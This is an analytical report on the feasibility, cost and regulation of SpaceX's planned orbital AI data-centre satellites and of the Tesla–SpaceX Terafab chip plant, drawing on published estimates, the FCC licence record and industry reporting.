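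Some ordinary spacecraft catch errors by running the same calculation on two processors and comparing the answers, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as lockstep processing. Using it for everything would halve the computing power. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends choosing the level of protection for each function. The software that steers the satellite needs the strongest protection, while most AI calculations can run on ordinary chips with error checks and spares.

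### Nobody to replace a broken chip

On the ground, a technician replaces a failed TPU. Google's engineers consider that impractical in space and would launch spare chips instead. A fleet also loses whole satellites to debris, failed thrusters and software faults. If it loses 10 percent of them a year, then over five years it delivers 79 percent of the computing it would have delivered without losses. At 20 percent a year, it delivers 63 percent.

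Operators also can't replace chips in orbit with newer, more efficient ones, as a data center owner short of power can on the ground. AI1's interchangeable payload lets SpaceX choose different chips before launch, but after that the satellite's solar array and radiator support the same chips until it retires. This weakens the case for orbit in the situation Musk describes, because when electricity is the limit, every watt should go to the best chip available.

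### Work for one rack and work for thousands

Chips inside a rack exchange data over short cables. In a ground data center, optical fibres join the racks into a single machine. Satellites have to use lasers instead of fibres, and current laser links are too slow for the most demanding work. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a cluster for large AI jobs needs about 10 terabits per second on each link between satellites. Commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, at most about a hundredth of that.

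Laser links between satellites can carry more data when the satellites fly close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a receiver twice as far away collects a quarter of the light, and less light means fewer bits per second. Starlink's links can span 5,400 kilometres. In Google's design, 81 satellites fly within one kilometre of a central one, with neighbours only 100 to 200 metres apart. That range would let enough light through to use the same kind of optical equipment as data centres, which needs hundreds of times more light than a typical long-range link delivers. In a laboratory test over a short distance, Google's engineers reached 1.6 terabits per second, counting both directions.

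Flying so close together seems feasible. Each satellite follows a slightly different orbit, and the group changes shape twice per orbit but stays together with only small corrections. The design would be awkward for AI1, though, because two satellites 70 metres wide whose centres are 100 metres apart could have a gap of only 30 metres. And 81 AI1s would hold about 5,800 chips, around 1 percent of what Colossus 2 appears to have.

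Answering users is much easier in orbit, because a single rack can handle the whole job. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough for a model with trillions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Text questions and answers also contain very little data. Even a rack producing a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send only 32 megabits per second. Turyshev estimates that a satellite with one good laser and four ground stations could average about 26 gigabits per second, roughly 800 times as much, after allowing for clouds and times when no station is in view. Satellites that process large amounts of video would come closer to that limit.

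Separate satellites are poorly suited to training a large model, because slow links between them would leave most of the chips waiting for each other's results. The link to the ground is a smaller obstacle, since an operator could upload the training data once and keep it in orbit. Training a small model that fits in one rack should work.

Turyshev thinks the best early uses are narrower than either of these. A computer in orbit can sort images from other satellites and send down only the useful ones, which saves scarce radio time. It can also share the antennas and lasers of an existing communications network. General computing for people on Earth, which is what Musk plans, has to compete directly with ground data centers without the advantage of being close to its data. SpaceX does have one advantage Turyshev lists, since it already owns a communications network.

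### What has flown so far

The start-up Starcloud was the first to use an Nvidia H100 chip in space. It trained a small language model on the chip with nanoGPT, a teaching program, and *Space-CIM* counts the experiment among the field's milestones. The flight showed that a powerful commercial chip can run in orbit. But one H100 draws up to 700 watts, so AI1 would have to remove more than 200 times as much heat.

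Google launched its first Suncatcher satellite, which carries four TPUs and was built with the Earth-imaging company Planet, on 1 October 2026. Google confirmed contact with the satellite and planned to collect data on stress, radiation and temperature over the following weeks, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026). The launch was part of the test, because a rocket shakes its cargo violently and subjects it to up to ten times the force of gravity (Rojas, 2026, in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). The mission should show whether the beam tests predicted the number of errors correctly. A single satellite can't test the close formation or the fast links, which are the most original parts of Google's design.

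Both experiments are far smaller than AI1. No one has yet run a full rack of AI chips in orbit or cooled one there.

### Kyber Galaxy and the two-ton satellite

On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, an orbital computer it designed with SpaceX. It links 72 Rubin chips with 36 ordinary processors and takes up a third of the space of the ground version, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026). It tolerates more radiation and can recover from flipped bits. It weighs about half a ton, has no internal cables, and uses materials that give off little gas in a vacuum (Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit*).

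Nvidia is marketing Kyber Galaxy for inference (running trained models to answer users), which separate racks do well. Nvidia says it leaves the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling and communications to its partners. The announcement therefore makes the chips less of a concern but doesn't show whether SpaceX can cool them.

Power may be tight as well. AI1's peak of 150 kilowatts allows about 2.1 kilowatts for each of the 72 chips, including its share of the memory, processors and networking. That is about what Blackwell chips use at Colossus 2, and Rubin chips can draw more. SpaceX could run the chips below full speed or enlarge the satellite. If Kyber Galaxy drew 200 kilowatts, AI1's present radiator would reach 92 °C even if it absorbed no heat from the Sun or the Earth.

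The low weight is the most ambitious part of the design. AI1's 70 kilowatts per ton equals 14 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev expects 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, including about 29 for the solar panels, batteries and radiator. His measure is somewhat stricter because it counts only power that reaches the computers at the end of the satellite's life. Dividing AI1's weight by its average computing power instead of its peak gives 18 kilograms per kilowatt, still only about half his lowest estimate.

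Adding up the parts shows how little room SpaceX has:

| Part of AI1 | Lightest case | Middling case |
|---|---|---|
| Kyber Galaxy | 0.5 tons | 0.5 tons |
| Solar array for 150 kW | 0.9 tons (165 watts per kilogram) | 1.5 tons (100 watts per kilogram) |
| Radiator, 110 square metres | 0.2 tons (2 kg per square metre) | 0.7 tons (6 kg per square metre) |
| Total | 1.6 tons | 2.7 tons |
| Left for everything else, out of 2.1 tons | 0.5 tons | None |

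"Everything else" includes the frame, thrusters, fuel, batteries, lasers and shielding. Turyshev's lowest figures for most of these total about 0.36 tons for a 100-kilowatt satellite, so AI1 could narrowly meet its target if every part were as light as his lowest figure for it.

SpaceX has a good record of building light satellites. Google's engineers estimate that a Starlink v2 mini produces 28 kilowatts and weighs 575 kilograms, or 49 kilowatts per ton. AI1 would need over 40 percent more power per ton while also carrying a radiator for a full rack of chips. A three- or four-ton version would still work, but SpaceX could fit fewer on each rocket.

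## What orbital data centers would cost and when they could fly

Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI by January 2029 at the latest. SpaceX would pay Nvidia about the same for a computer whether it went to Memphis or to orbit. Musk would therefore be right only if the savings on land, buildings, cooling and electricity exceeded the added cost of satellites, rockets and machines that nobody can repair.

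### What 120 kilowatts cost on the ground

The 72 chips in one AI1 satellite use 120 kilowatts on average. At Epoch's prices for the GB300, they would cost $2.7 million to $3.5 million whether they ran in orbit or on the ground.

On the ground they also need a building, cooling and a power supply. Turyshev allows $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt of computing for this infrastructure. The upper figure looks too high, because Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 is about $38,000 per kilowatt with the chips included. Subtracting the chips leaves $15,000 to $20,000, and part of that pays for network equipment that a satellite needs too. A range of $10,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt seems fair, or $1.2 million to $2.4 million for 120 kilowatts.

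Electricity adds less to the cost. With cooling and other losses, the computers would draw up to 168 kilowatts, or 7.4 gigawatt-hours over five years, which would cost about $740,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Orbit could therefore save at most $1.9 million to $3.1 million per satellite over five years. This estimate favors Musk's claim because it counts the whole cost of the building against its first five years. A real building would last for decades and house several generations of chips, while retiring a satellite means losing its solar panels and radiator too.

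### What the rocket costs

The cost of launching a kilowatt of computing is a simple product:

launch cost per kilowatt = satellite mass per kilowatt × launch price per kilogram

AI1 is supposed to weigh about 2.1 tons, or 18 kilograms per kilowatt of average computing. Turyshev's working figure is 40 kilograms per kilowatt. His comparison with the Falcon 9 implies a public price of about $3,400 per kilogram for a dedicated launch to low Earth orbit. Musk's figure of "under $100 a pound" is equivalent to less than about $220 per kilogram.

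| Launch price | AI1 as planned (18 kg per kW) | Turyshev's satellite (40 kg per kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, $3,400 per kg | $61,000 per kW | $136,000 per kW |
| Musk's target, $220 per kg | $4,000 per kW | $8,800 per kW |
| A hundredth of Falcon 9's price, $34 per kg | $600 per kW | $1,400 per kW |

The last row is there because Musk promised both a 100-fold cut and a price under $100 a pound, but going from Falcon 9's public price to $100 a pound is only a 15-fold cut.

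At $3,400 per kilogram, launching one AI1 would cost $7.3 million. The same computing on the ground costs $4.7 million to $6.7 million, including chips, infrastructure and five years of electricity, so orbit would cost more even if the satellite and its chips were free.

SpaceX pays less than its list price for its own launches. In 2020 one of its directors, Christopher Couluris, said a Falcon 9 launch cost the company $28 million. If the rocket carries about 17 tons and its lower stage comes back, that is about $1,600 per kilogram, or $3.4 million for an AI1. The launch would still cost more than everything orbit could save. The dawn-dusk orbit would raise the cost slightly, because a rocket heading there gets no help from the Earth's rotation and can carry less.

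### What the satellite may cost

If Starship reaches Musk's price, launching an AI1 would cost only about $470,000, and the satellite itself would become the main expense. Without its half-ton computer, AI1's body should weigh about 1.6 tons. SpaceX would have to build that body for less than the remaining savings.

Satellite failures would also raise the cost, because the chips on board would be lost. If SpaceX lost 10 percent of its fleet each year, it would need 27 percent more satellites to deliver the same computing over five years. The extra chips alone would cost $0.7 million to $0.9 million per satellite, more than the launch.

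The table shows the most SpaceX could pay to build each kilogram of the satellite's body and still match the cost of a data center on the ground. These limits are for launches at $220 per kilogram and chips priced at the middle of Epoch's range.

| Satellites lost per year | Ground infrastructure at $10,000 per kW | Ground infrastructure at $20,000 per kW |
|---|---|---|
| None | $890 per kg | $1,630 per kg |
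| 3 percent | $670 per kg | $1,350 per kg |
| 10 percent | $240 per kg | $810 per kg |

For comparison, an airliner costs very roughly $1,200 per kilogram and a car about $25. SpaceX would have to build its satellites for about the same price per kilogram as an airliner, and probably less. That is not absurd for a company that mass-produces satellites, but it leaves little room for AI1 to gain weight. If the satellite weighed four tons, the $670 in the second row would fall to about $200.

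SpaceX wants its own cell factory because it needs space-worthy solar cells at close to ground prices. At the American price for ground panels, up to 30 cents per watt, a 150-kilowatt array would cost less than $50,000. At $10 per watt, it would cost $1.5 million, which would use up the entire building budget in the cheaper ground case even if no satellite ever failed.

### Three published estimates

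Turyshev sets out the comparison as a condition that an orbital data center must meet:

(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_terr

where:

- L is the launch price per kilogram;
- B is the cost of building and testing the satellite, per kilogram;
- m is the satellite's mass per kilowatt of computing;
- C_link and C_ops are the costs of communications and operations, per kilowatt;
- C_terr is the cost of infrastructure on the ground, per kilowatt.

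At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, matching a ground cost of $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt means that building and launching the satellite can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, not counting communications, operations or lost satellites. Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that. At the $250 limit, Musk's launch figure of $220 per kilogram would leave $30 per kilogram to build the satellite, not much more than a car costs per kilogram.

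Turyshev's result depends heavily on the satellite's mass. If SpaceX achieves 18 kilograms per kilowatt, the allowable cost under the same formula is $560 to $2,200 per kilogram, and Musk's launch price would leave a realistic amount of that for the satellite. So Turyshev and SpaceX disagree largely about whether AI1 can weigh half of what he thinks such a satellite must weigh.

Google's engineers reached a more favourable result in their Suncatcher study. They assumed a satellite like the Starlink v2 mini, at about 20 kilograms per kilowatt, and spread its launch cost over five years. At $3,600 per kilogram, launch costs about $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, it costs about $810, which is within the $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt that they estimate a ground data center spends on power each year. But the comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, which is the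 larger expense once launches are cheap.

In a study by a company with its own AI satellites, launch prices fall to the necessary $200 at least five years after the latest date Musk gave. According to the study, SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it has launched doubles. If that continues, the price will reach $200 in the mid-2030s, which would take about 180 Starship flights a year.

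Starcloud, the start-up that flew the first H100 in space, was far more optimistic in a 2024 white paper. It estimated that a 40 MW data center would cost $167 million over ten years on the ground, mostly for electricity, and $8.2 million in space. Starcloud assumed that a single $5 million launch could carry the whole data center. At AI1's mass per kilowatt, 40 MW would weigh about 710 tons, and launching it at Musk's $220 per kilogram would cost $157 million, nearly as much as Starcloud's ten-year total for the ground. Starcloud also budgeted $2 million for solar panels, or 5 cents per watt, which is half the world price of an ordinary panel for a roof or field, and assumed that the satellite's body would cost no more than a building.

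### Why everything depends on Starship

Starship's designers want it to lift about 100 tons. At $220 per kilogram, a full load would bring in $22 million, which has to cover propellant, ground crew, repairs, the launch site and a share of the rocket itself. Propellant costs only roughly $1 million a flight, so physics doesn't rule out Musk's price. But discarding an upper stage on every flight very likely would rule it out. If the stage cost $30 million to build, using it once would add $300 per kilogram, compared with $30 if it flew ten times.

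By the start of 2026, Starship had made eleven test flights since April 2023, but SpaceX had reused only the rocket's lower stage, called the booster. It had caught three boosters in the arms of the launch tower and flown two of them again. It had never recovered an upper stage for reuse. Of the five upper stages that flew in 2025, three broke up and two came down in the Indian Ocean as planned. Those two had each released eight dummy Starlink satellites, the only payloads Starship had deployed in space, on flights that deliberately stopped short of a full orbit.

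Musk hoped at Davos that SpaceX would prove full reuse in 2026, which required bringing an upper stage back from orbit in good condition and flying it again. The booster took 18 months to get from its first flight to its first catch, and another seven months to its first reflight. Reusing an upper stage is harder because it re-enters the atmosphere at orbital speed and must survive far more heat. Given how long the booster took, SpaceX was unlikely to do all this within the year.

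Even a successful reflight would not make launches cheap immediately. SpaceX first reused a Falcon 9 booster in 2017, and the rocket's list price has risen since. Reuse lowered the company's own costs, but SpaceX kept most of the savings because no competitor forced it to cut prices. SpaceX would get the full benefit when launching its own satellites, but only after it learned to fly the same upper stage many times with little repair between flights.

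### How many satellites it would take

Matching the 946 MW that Colossus 2 had in June 2026 would take about 7,900 AI1 satellites. SpaceX already has more satellites than that in orbit, at least 11,000 according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), but AI1 is several times as heavy as the Starlink satellites it launches now.

| | 7,900 satellites on Falcon 9 | 7,900 satellites on Starship |
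|---|---|---|
| Total mass | 17,000 tons | 17,000 tons |
| Flights, by mass alone | About 1,000 | About 170 |
| Launch cost | $57 billion at the public price | $3.7 billion at Musk's price |

SpaceX launched the Falcon 9 about 165 times in 2025, so the first option would occupy the entire fleet for six years. It would also cost more than Colossus 2, which Epoch estimates at about $36 billion. Without Starship, Starmind could be an experiment but could not replace data centers on the ground.

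Starship could feasibly make the flights needed for one Colossus, but relieving the American grid would take many more. Turyshev uses government-funded projections in which the average power drawn by American data centers grows by 3.4 to 9.2 GW a year between 2023 and 2028. Putting just that growth in orbit would take 28,000 to 77,000 AI1s every year, or 600 to 1,600 Starship flights. Musk hopes to launch 10 GW of satellites a year by around the end of 2028, which would take some 1,400 flights a year, or about four a day. His figure of 100 GW a year would take nearly forty a day.

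### The licence

On 30 January 2026, eight days after Musk spoke at Davos, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to launch up to one million satellites. The FCC licenses American satellites because they use radio. SpaceX's application called the proposed satellites a "first step" towards a civilization able to "harness the Sun's full power", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

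On 25 November, the FCC approved SpaceX's plan to deploy a million satellites as an orbital data center constellation. Jewett (2026) calls the approval sweeping in *FCC Approves SpaceX’s 1-Million Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. SpaceX had asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines, but the order includes them. Newsweek reports that the company must start deploying satellites by November 2033, have 10 percent of the million in place by 2035, and have half in place by November 2038. The build-out can continue through 2040, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026).

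These terms are lenient at first. The FCC normally expects an operator to launch half of a constellation within six years, but SpaceX has twelve years to do so. A single satellite in orbit would meet the first deadline.

The later ones are extremely demanding. A hundred thousand AI1s would supply 12 GW of computing, slightly less than the 13 GW of data centers that SpaceX plans to add on the ground in 2027 alone. To reach that number by the end of 2035, starting in the autumn of 2027, SpaceX would have to launch about 12,000 satellites a year, which is more than it has in orbit today. Reaching 500,000 by November 2038 would then take about eight Starship flights a day, not counting replacements for worn-out satellites.

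The approval is weak evidence of how many satellites will fly. Newsweek notes that the authorization doesn't specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million, and that the company once sought 42,000 satellites for its existing network. SpaceX has launched about a quarter of that number. An operator has good reason to request more satellites than it expects to launch, since a large licence costs little and a small one may limit it later.

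SpaceX must report twice a year how many Starmind satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth and how many it has removed from service. Those reports should eventually show the fleet's satellite losses, which strongly affect the cost comparison.

### Debris and the 600-kilometre line

SpaceX's application left out some of the information on orbital debris that the FCC's rules require. When the FCC asked about the missing information, SpaceX replied that it would start with orbits below 600 kilometres, for which it had supplied a detailed analysis of collision risk, and would provide more later. SpaceX has not settled on a plan for disposing of satellites above that height.

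At 500 or 600 kilometres, drag from the thin atmosphere brings a dead satellite down within years, or at worst a few decades. Above 1,000 kilometres, a dead satellite can stay up for centuries. SpaceX applied for orbits as high as 2,000 kilometres, where any satellite that failed would stay up almost permanently.

SpaceX told the FCC that each satellite would have redundant propulsion and enough fuel to avoid collisions and dispose of itself at the end of its life. Some would burn up in the atmosphere, and others would move to disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, objected that long-lived disposal orbits could fill regions that are now fairly empty, and that nobody has a reliable remedy for a satellite that fails on its way to an orbit around the Sun. It also warned about crowding in sun-synchronous orbits, which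 include AI1's dawn-dusk orbit. Satellites that photograph the Earth also use sun-synchronous orbits, because these take them over each place at the same local time every day.

The astrophysicist Adam Becker told the Associated Press that the result could be "a cascading set of space junk collisions". One collision would produce thousands of fragments, some of which would hit other satellites and produce more. Working satellites can steer out of the way, so the danger comes mainly from those that have failed. If 1 percent of a million satellites failed in orbit, 10,000 would be dead, almost as many as SpaceX operates now. The FCC answered that Starmind is consistent with its debris rules. That claim is more plausible for the first few thousand satellites in low orbits than for a million, because there is no settled plan for disposing of satellites in the high orbits.

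NASA also raised concerns about debris, collisions and keeping launch windows open. SpaceX (2026) replied that it was working directly with the agency under existing agreements to protect inhabited spacecraft and science missions.

### Astronomers and competitors

The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to deny the application and said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. It argues that Starmind's satellites would be larger, brighter and more numerous than existing ones, and would stay visible for longer. AI1's orbit is part of the reason. An ordinary satellite goes dark when it passes into the Earth's shadow, but AI1 is useful because it stays in sunlight. Its solar array measures 600 square metres.

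If a million satellites were spread evenly around the Earth 600 kilometres up, roughly 4 percent of them, or more than 40,000, would be above an observer's horizon at any moment, compared with fewer than 500 of today's SpaceX satellites. Many would be low in the sky or too faint to see without a telescope, but a telescope taking long exposures of faint galaxies would record their trails.

Critics also fear pollution from launches and re-entries. If a million AI1s each lasted five years and then burned up in the atmosphere, about 1,200 tons of satellite would come down every day. Dust from space adds very roughly 50 tons a day. Scientists know little about what so much vaporised metal would do to the upper atmosphere.

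The FCC declined to consider environmental objections, saying it had no authority over them. SpaceX had argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, did not apply to the licence, and that an FCC review would duplicate the work of other agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The duplication argument has some force for launches, which the FAA licenses, but it is less convincing for the combined effect of a million satellites, which no launch licence covers.

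Amazon's satellite subsidiary, Kuiper Systems, and the satellite communications company Viasat also petitioned the FCC to deny the application. Both compete with Starlink, so they would gain from a delay, but they also have a legitimate interest in the radio spectrum. Starmind would send most of its data by laser and use radio to supplement the lasers and control the satellites. The radio links would use part of the Ka-band, a range of frequencies that Amazon and Viasat also use.

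Operators that want the same frequencies normally apply together in a "processing round", and the FCC makes them share. SpaceX asked to skip this step. In return it offered to cause no interference to the other systems and to claim no protection from theirs, so Starmind would have to give way if two signals clashed. This would protect competitors well if they could detect the interference and trace it to one of a very large number of satellites. The FCC concluded that the constellation "serves the public interest".

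### Could it happen by January 2029?

In November 2026 Musk guessed that the first launch would be in the third quarter of 2027. His dates differ from those in the licence by years.

| Date | What Musk expects | What the licence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2027 | First launch | |
| Around the end of 2028 | 10 GW of satellites a year | |
| January 2029 at the latest | Space is the cheapest place for AI | |
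| 2029 or 2030 | 100 GW of satellites a year | |
| November 2033 | | First satellite deployed |
| 2035 | | 100,000 satellites |
| November 2038 | | 500,000 satellites |

A launch in 2027 is possible. SpaceX has the licence, a computer designed for the purpose and a rocket, the Falcon 9, that could carry a prototype if Starship were late. Lower costs by January 2029 are very unlikely. Within 15 to 18 months of the first launch, SpaceX would have to cut launch prices 15-fold, build thousands of satellites at about the same price per kilogram as an airliner, and keep them at roughly half the mass Turyshev considers realistic. It would also need to know how many satellites fail each year, and little more than a year of operation is too short to establish how many will last five years.

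SpaceX may have good reason to launch satellites long before they are the cheapest option, because powered chips are so scarce that even an expensive way to run more of them can make money. At the rent Google has agreed to pay for chips on the ground, the 72 chips on an AI1 satellite would bring in $7.3 million a year, enough to pay for its launch at Falcon 9's public price. Customers might pay less for chips in orbit, though, because chips spread across separate satellites are poorly suited to training large models.

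A ground data center would earn the same rent at a lower cost, so this argument works only if SpaceX cannot get enough sites on land, which Musk predicted in August would happen in about 2029. But companies can also avoid the grid on land by using solar panels and batteries. For a 1 GW site running on solar power alone, these would cost about $9 billion to $11 billion, or around $10,000 per kilowatt, before any allowance for winter. This assumes a little over $1 per watt for installed panels and the battery price Gillett cites. Launching an AI1 at Musk's price would cost less than half as much per kilowatt, but SpaceX would still have to build the satellite and replace it after about five years, while the panels would last for decades. Orbital data centers would be the better choice only if permits and land for solar-powered sites became harder to get than a fleet of fully reusable rockets.

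## Terafab and how the companies' plans fit together

Six days after telling Davos that electricity would limit AI, Musk said on Tesla's earnings call of 28 January 2026 that the company would have to build a huge chip factory, which he called the TeraFab. Tesla needed it to remove "the probable constraint in three or four years", the supply of chips, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026). This plan seems odd if the world will soon have more chips than it can power.

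Part of the contradiction disappears because the two statements were about different chips. At Davos, Musk was talking about data centers. On the call, he was talking about the processors in Tesla's cars and its humanoid robot, Optimus, which run on batteries and don't need a substation. *Citing 'Geopolitical Risk,' Elon Musk Reiterates Tesla's 'TeraFab' Chip-Building Effort* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that he called chip production a limiting factor for Tesla's growth. He also said Tesla had enough chips and memory for the next three years, according to the summary in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The factory was for later years, in case suppliers fell short or a geopolitical crisis cut them off.

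By March he was including data centers in space. When he presented the project, now spelled Terafab, he said existing suppliers were expanding too slowly. "We need the chips, so we build the Terafab," he explained, according to Fortune (2026). S&P Global reported that he expected Tesla and SpaceX to need more chips than the world makes. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, he argued that today's suppliers can't make enough chips to produce Optimus on a large scale, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

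Tesla seems to be having trouble getting chips. *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机* (张, 2026) reports that Tesla's next processor, AI5, may miss volume production in 2027, partly because a design partner gave its limited share of TSMC's capacity to more profitable orders from customers such as Microsoft and Google. Musk still expects volume production around the second quarter of that year.

### When chips would become the limit

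Musk's statements are consistent if power limits AI until satellites can supply it, and chips limit AI afterwards. His dates fit this reading, since he hopes to reach 100 GW of AI satellites a year in 2029 or 2030, about when he expects chips to run short. The table compares his hopes with projected world sales of AI chips, assuming the power they need keeps growing 1.75- to 2-fold a year.

| Year | AI chips sold worldwide | Satellites at Musk's hoped-for rate | Share of the world's chips |
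|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 55–120 GW | 10 GW | 8–18% |
| 2029 | 96–240 GW | 100 GW | 42% to slightly more than all |
| 2030 | 170–480 GW | 100 GW | 21–59% |

SpaceX could probably buy enough chips for 10 GW of satellites from Nvidia and others. For 100 GW, it would have to outbid most of the industry, and building its own chip factory would start to make sense.

Terafab's long-term goal is even larger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its share-offering prospectus, gives the goal as "producing one terawatt of compute hardware each year". That is 33 to 56 times the power of all the AI chips sold in 2026. Running one year's output would take twice the electricity the United States uses. Nobody could power that many chips on Earth, so the full-sized factory makes sense only if Musk is right about running them in orbit.

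The part of the output meant for Earth is harder to reconcile with Musk's view of the grid. He spoke of chips for 100 to 200 GW of computing a year on Earth, while American electricity output grows by only 15 to 20 GW a year at the rate discussed at Davos. If the chips go into private cars, the conflict is small. A car that drives for an hour a day uses its processor about 4 percent of the time, so 200 GW of chips would draw 8 GW on average. But the same chips in robots working 16 hours a day would average 133 GW, and data centers would need more.

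The reading also depends on Musk's schedule for launching the satellites, which is very unlikely to hold. If Terafab opened on time and the satellites were late, the factory itself would create a surplus of chips with no power to run them.

### The plant and its owners

Terafab is a joint venture of Tesla and SpaceX. Intel joined in April 2026 and is licensing its most advanced manufacturing process, 14A, to the project. The companies plan a research plant beside Tesla's factory in Austin and a much larger production site in Grimes County, Texas. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) reports that the production site could eventually cover 100 million square feet, five times the size of the world's largest building today.

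Terafab would make two main kinds of processor, one for Tesla's cars and robots and one for SpaceX's satellites. Construction Dive reported that about 80 percent of the output is for space. Peddie's *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab* describes the space chips as radiation-hardened, which would reduce the errors that Google found in its beam tests.

Musk also wants to make memory and package the finished chips on the same site. The industry usually divides this work among specialists in several countries. He hopes that putting everything in one building will cut the time it takes to design and test a new chip from 6–9 months to a few weeks.

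Terafab has told equipment suppliers that it wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, with 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic, according to a Nikkei report that 张 cites. The industry blogger damnang2 estimates that a million wafers is roughly 70 percent of TSMC's total monthly output.

Even that would fall far short of a terawatt. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest pieces of silicon, enough for 30 processors like Nvidia's Blackwell. At 2.1 kilowatts per processor, one wafer yields 63 kilowatts of computing. A year's output of 3.6 million logic wafers would yield about 230 GW if none had defects. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* estimates that a terawatt a year would take more than 150 chip plants of ordinary size and trillions of dollars.

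The published costs vary because they describe different parts of the project. Musk first spoke of $20 billion to $25 billion. In June, *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (Zafar, 2026) gave $55 billion. According to Manufacturing Today's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab*, the Texas governor's office puts the first phase, in Grimes County, at $16.8 billion and says it would create 3,000 jobs. Spread over 100 million square feet, that is $168 per square foot, closer to the price of a warehouse than a chip plant, so it can pay for only a small part of the final site. In October Musk said the total could exceed $100 billion.

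Peddie notes that the plant will run on natural gas instead of solar power. Making a wafer takes very roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours, so a million wafers a month would take 2.7 GW around the clock, enough to run about 900,000 AI chips. Terafab would therefore compete with data centers for the gas turbines that Musk says are sold out. Nearly 900 residents of Grimes County have signed a petition about the project.

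### Why a chip plant takes years

A leading-edge chip plant usually takes three to five years to build, according to 史 (2026), in *马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心” 或需英特尔工厂救急代工*. The shell is relatively easy to build, but the plant also needs cleanrooms with filters that remove almost all dust, floors that barely vibrate, and supplies of very pure water and gases. Technicians then install and align hundreds of machines.

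The most important machines print the chip's patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs up to $400 million. In the summer of 2026, Terafab's team told ASML it might want as many as 100 between 2027 and 2030. ASML sold 48 in 2025, yam News reported, so an order of 100 would take about half of that output every year for four years. At $400 million each, 100 machines would cost $40 billion, more than twice the budget for the first phase.

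The request is at least consistent with the 2032 goal. If an EUV machine can print about 115,000 layers a month, and logic wafers need 25 EUV layers and memory wafers need five, then making a million wafers a month in the planned mix would take roughly 95 machines.

ASML has left most of this demand out of its production forecasts because insiders consider the plan too ambitious. Its chief executive called Musk very serious but warned that there aren't enough advanced machines for everyone, according to IO+. Musk has said ASML and other suppliers will speed up their deliveries, Tom's Hardware reported in October (*Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*).

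A fully equipped plant may still be unable to make good chips. A wafer goes through about a thousand steps over two or three months, and a mistake in almost any of them can ruin a chip. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the share of working chips after *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. After a thousand steps, 37 percent of the chips work if *p* is 99.9 percent, and 90 percent work if it is 99.99 percent. Engineers have to find the faulty steps one by one, and they may wait weeks to learn whether a correction worked. Musk's single building would save shipping time, but the wafers would still have to go through all the steps.

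Musk wants a first test chip from Austin in May or June 2027 and volume production at the main plant by the third quarter of 2028. He called this schedule "very aggressive" and said he put "big error bars" on it, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

Comparisons with more experienced companies suggest that he is right to doubt it. When Musk presented Terafab in March 2026, TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona plant and expected high-volume production there in the second half of 2027, at least 15 months later. Intel plans internal trial production on its 14A process in the second half of 2027 and volume production in 2028 if all goes well. Terafab's first factory would have to match Intel, which invented the process.

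Construction has begun. Jin (2026) reported in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* that photographs of a Texas site in late September showed concrete foundations and steel reinforcement for the next sections. SemiAnalysis expected the building to take 15 months and the equipment another six, according to 钛媒体's *马斯克旗下Terafab项目或在明年年中迎来首台EUV光刻设备*. If those 21 months start with the late-September foundations, the machines would be in place around the end of June 2028, leaving at most three months to get them making good chips.

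The first delay came before the end of 2026. ASML was to deliver an EUV machine to Austin by December, but delivery slipped to early 2027 because the test line wasn't ready, according to a report in The Information that Prior (2026) summarises in *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla To Weigh Intel As Backup Chipmaker*. The machine may then have to wait, because SemiAnalysis didn't expect the main structure of the research plant to be finished until late 2027, months after Musk wants his test chip, Eastmoney reported in October.

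Tesla has discussed having Intel's existing factories make its chips if Terafab falls behind. The AI5 chip doesn't depend on Terafab, since TSMC and Samsung are to make it. Samsung has begun trial production in Taylor, Texas.

Memory may be even harder than logic. TechInsights (2026) calls it the key question for Terafab, which could work with Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron or develop the technology itself. 史 reports that Terafab is talking to memory makers, but those companies can already sell everything they make.

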